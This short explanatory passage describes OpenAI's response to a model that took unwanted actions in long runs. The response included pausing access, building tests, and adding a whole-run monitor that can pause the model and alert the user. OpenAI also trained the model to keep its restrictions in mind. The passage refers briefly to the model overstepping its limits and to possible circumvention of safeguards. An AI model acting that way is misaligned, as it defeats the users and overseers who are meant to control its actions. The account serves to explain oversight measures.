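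OpenAI paused access to the model, built tests from the failures and added a monitor, but it did not shorten the model's horizon. The monitor reviews the whole run, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something no one would approve, and it can pause the model and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. These results are OpenAI's own assessments.

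One of OpenAI's fixes made the model better at long tasks. Its earlier models remembered their instructions less well as runs grew longer, so OpenAI trained the new model to remember them, which kept it within its limits for longer. An agent that forgets a restriction after several hours is dangerous because its memory is limited, and giving less weight to distant rewards would not have helped it remember.
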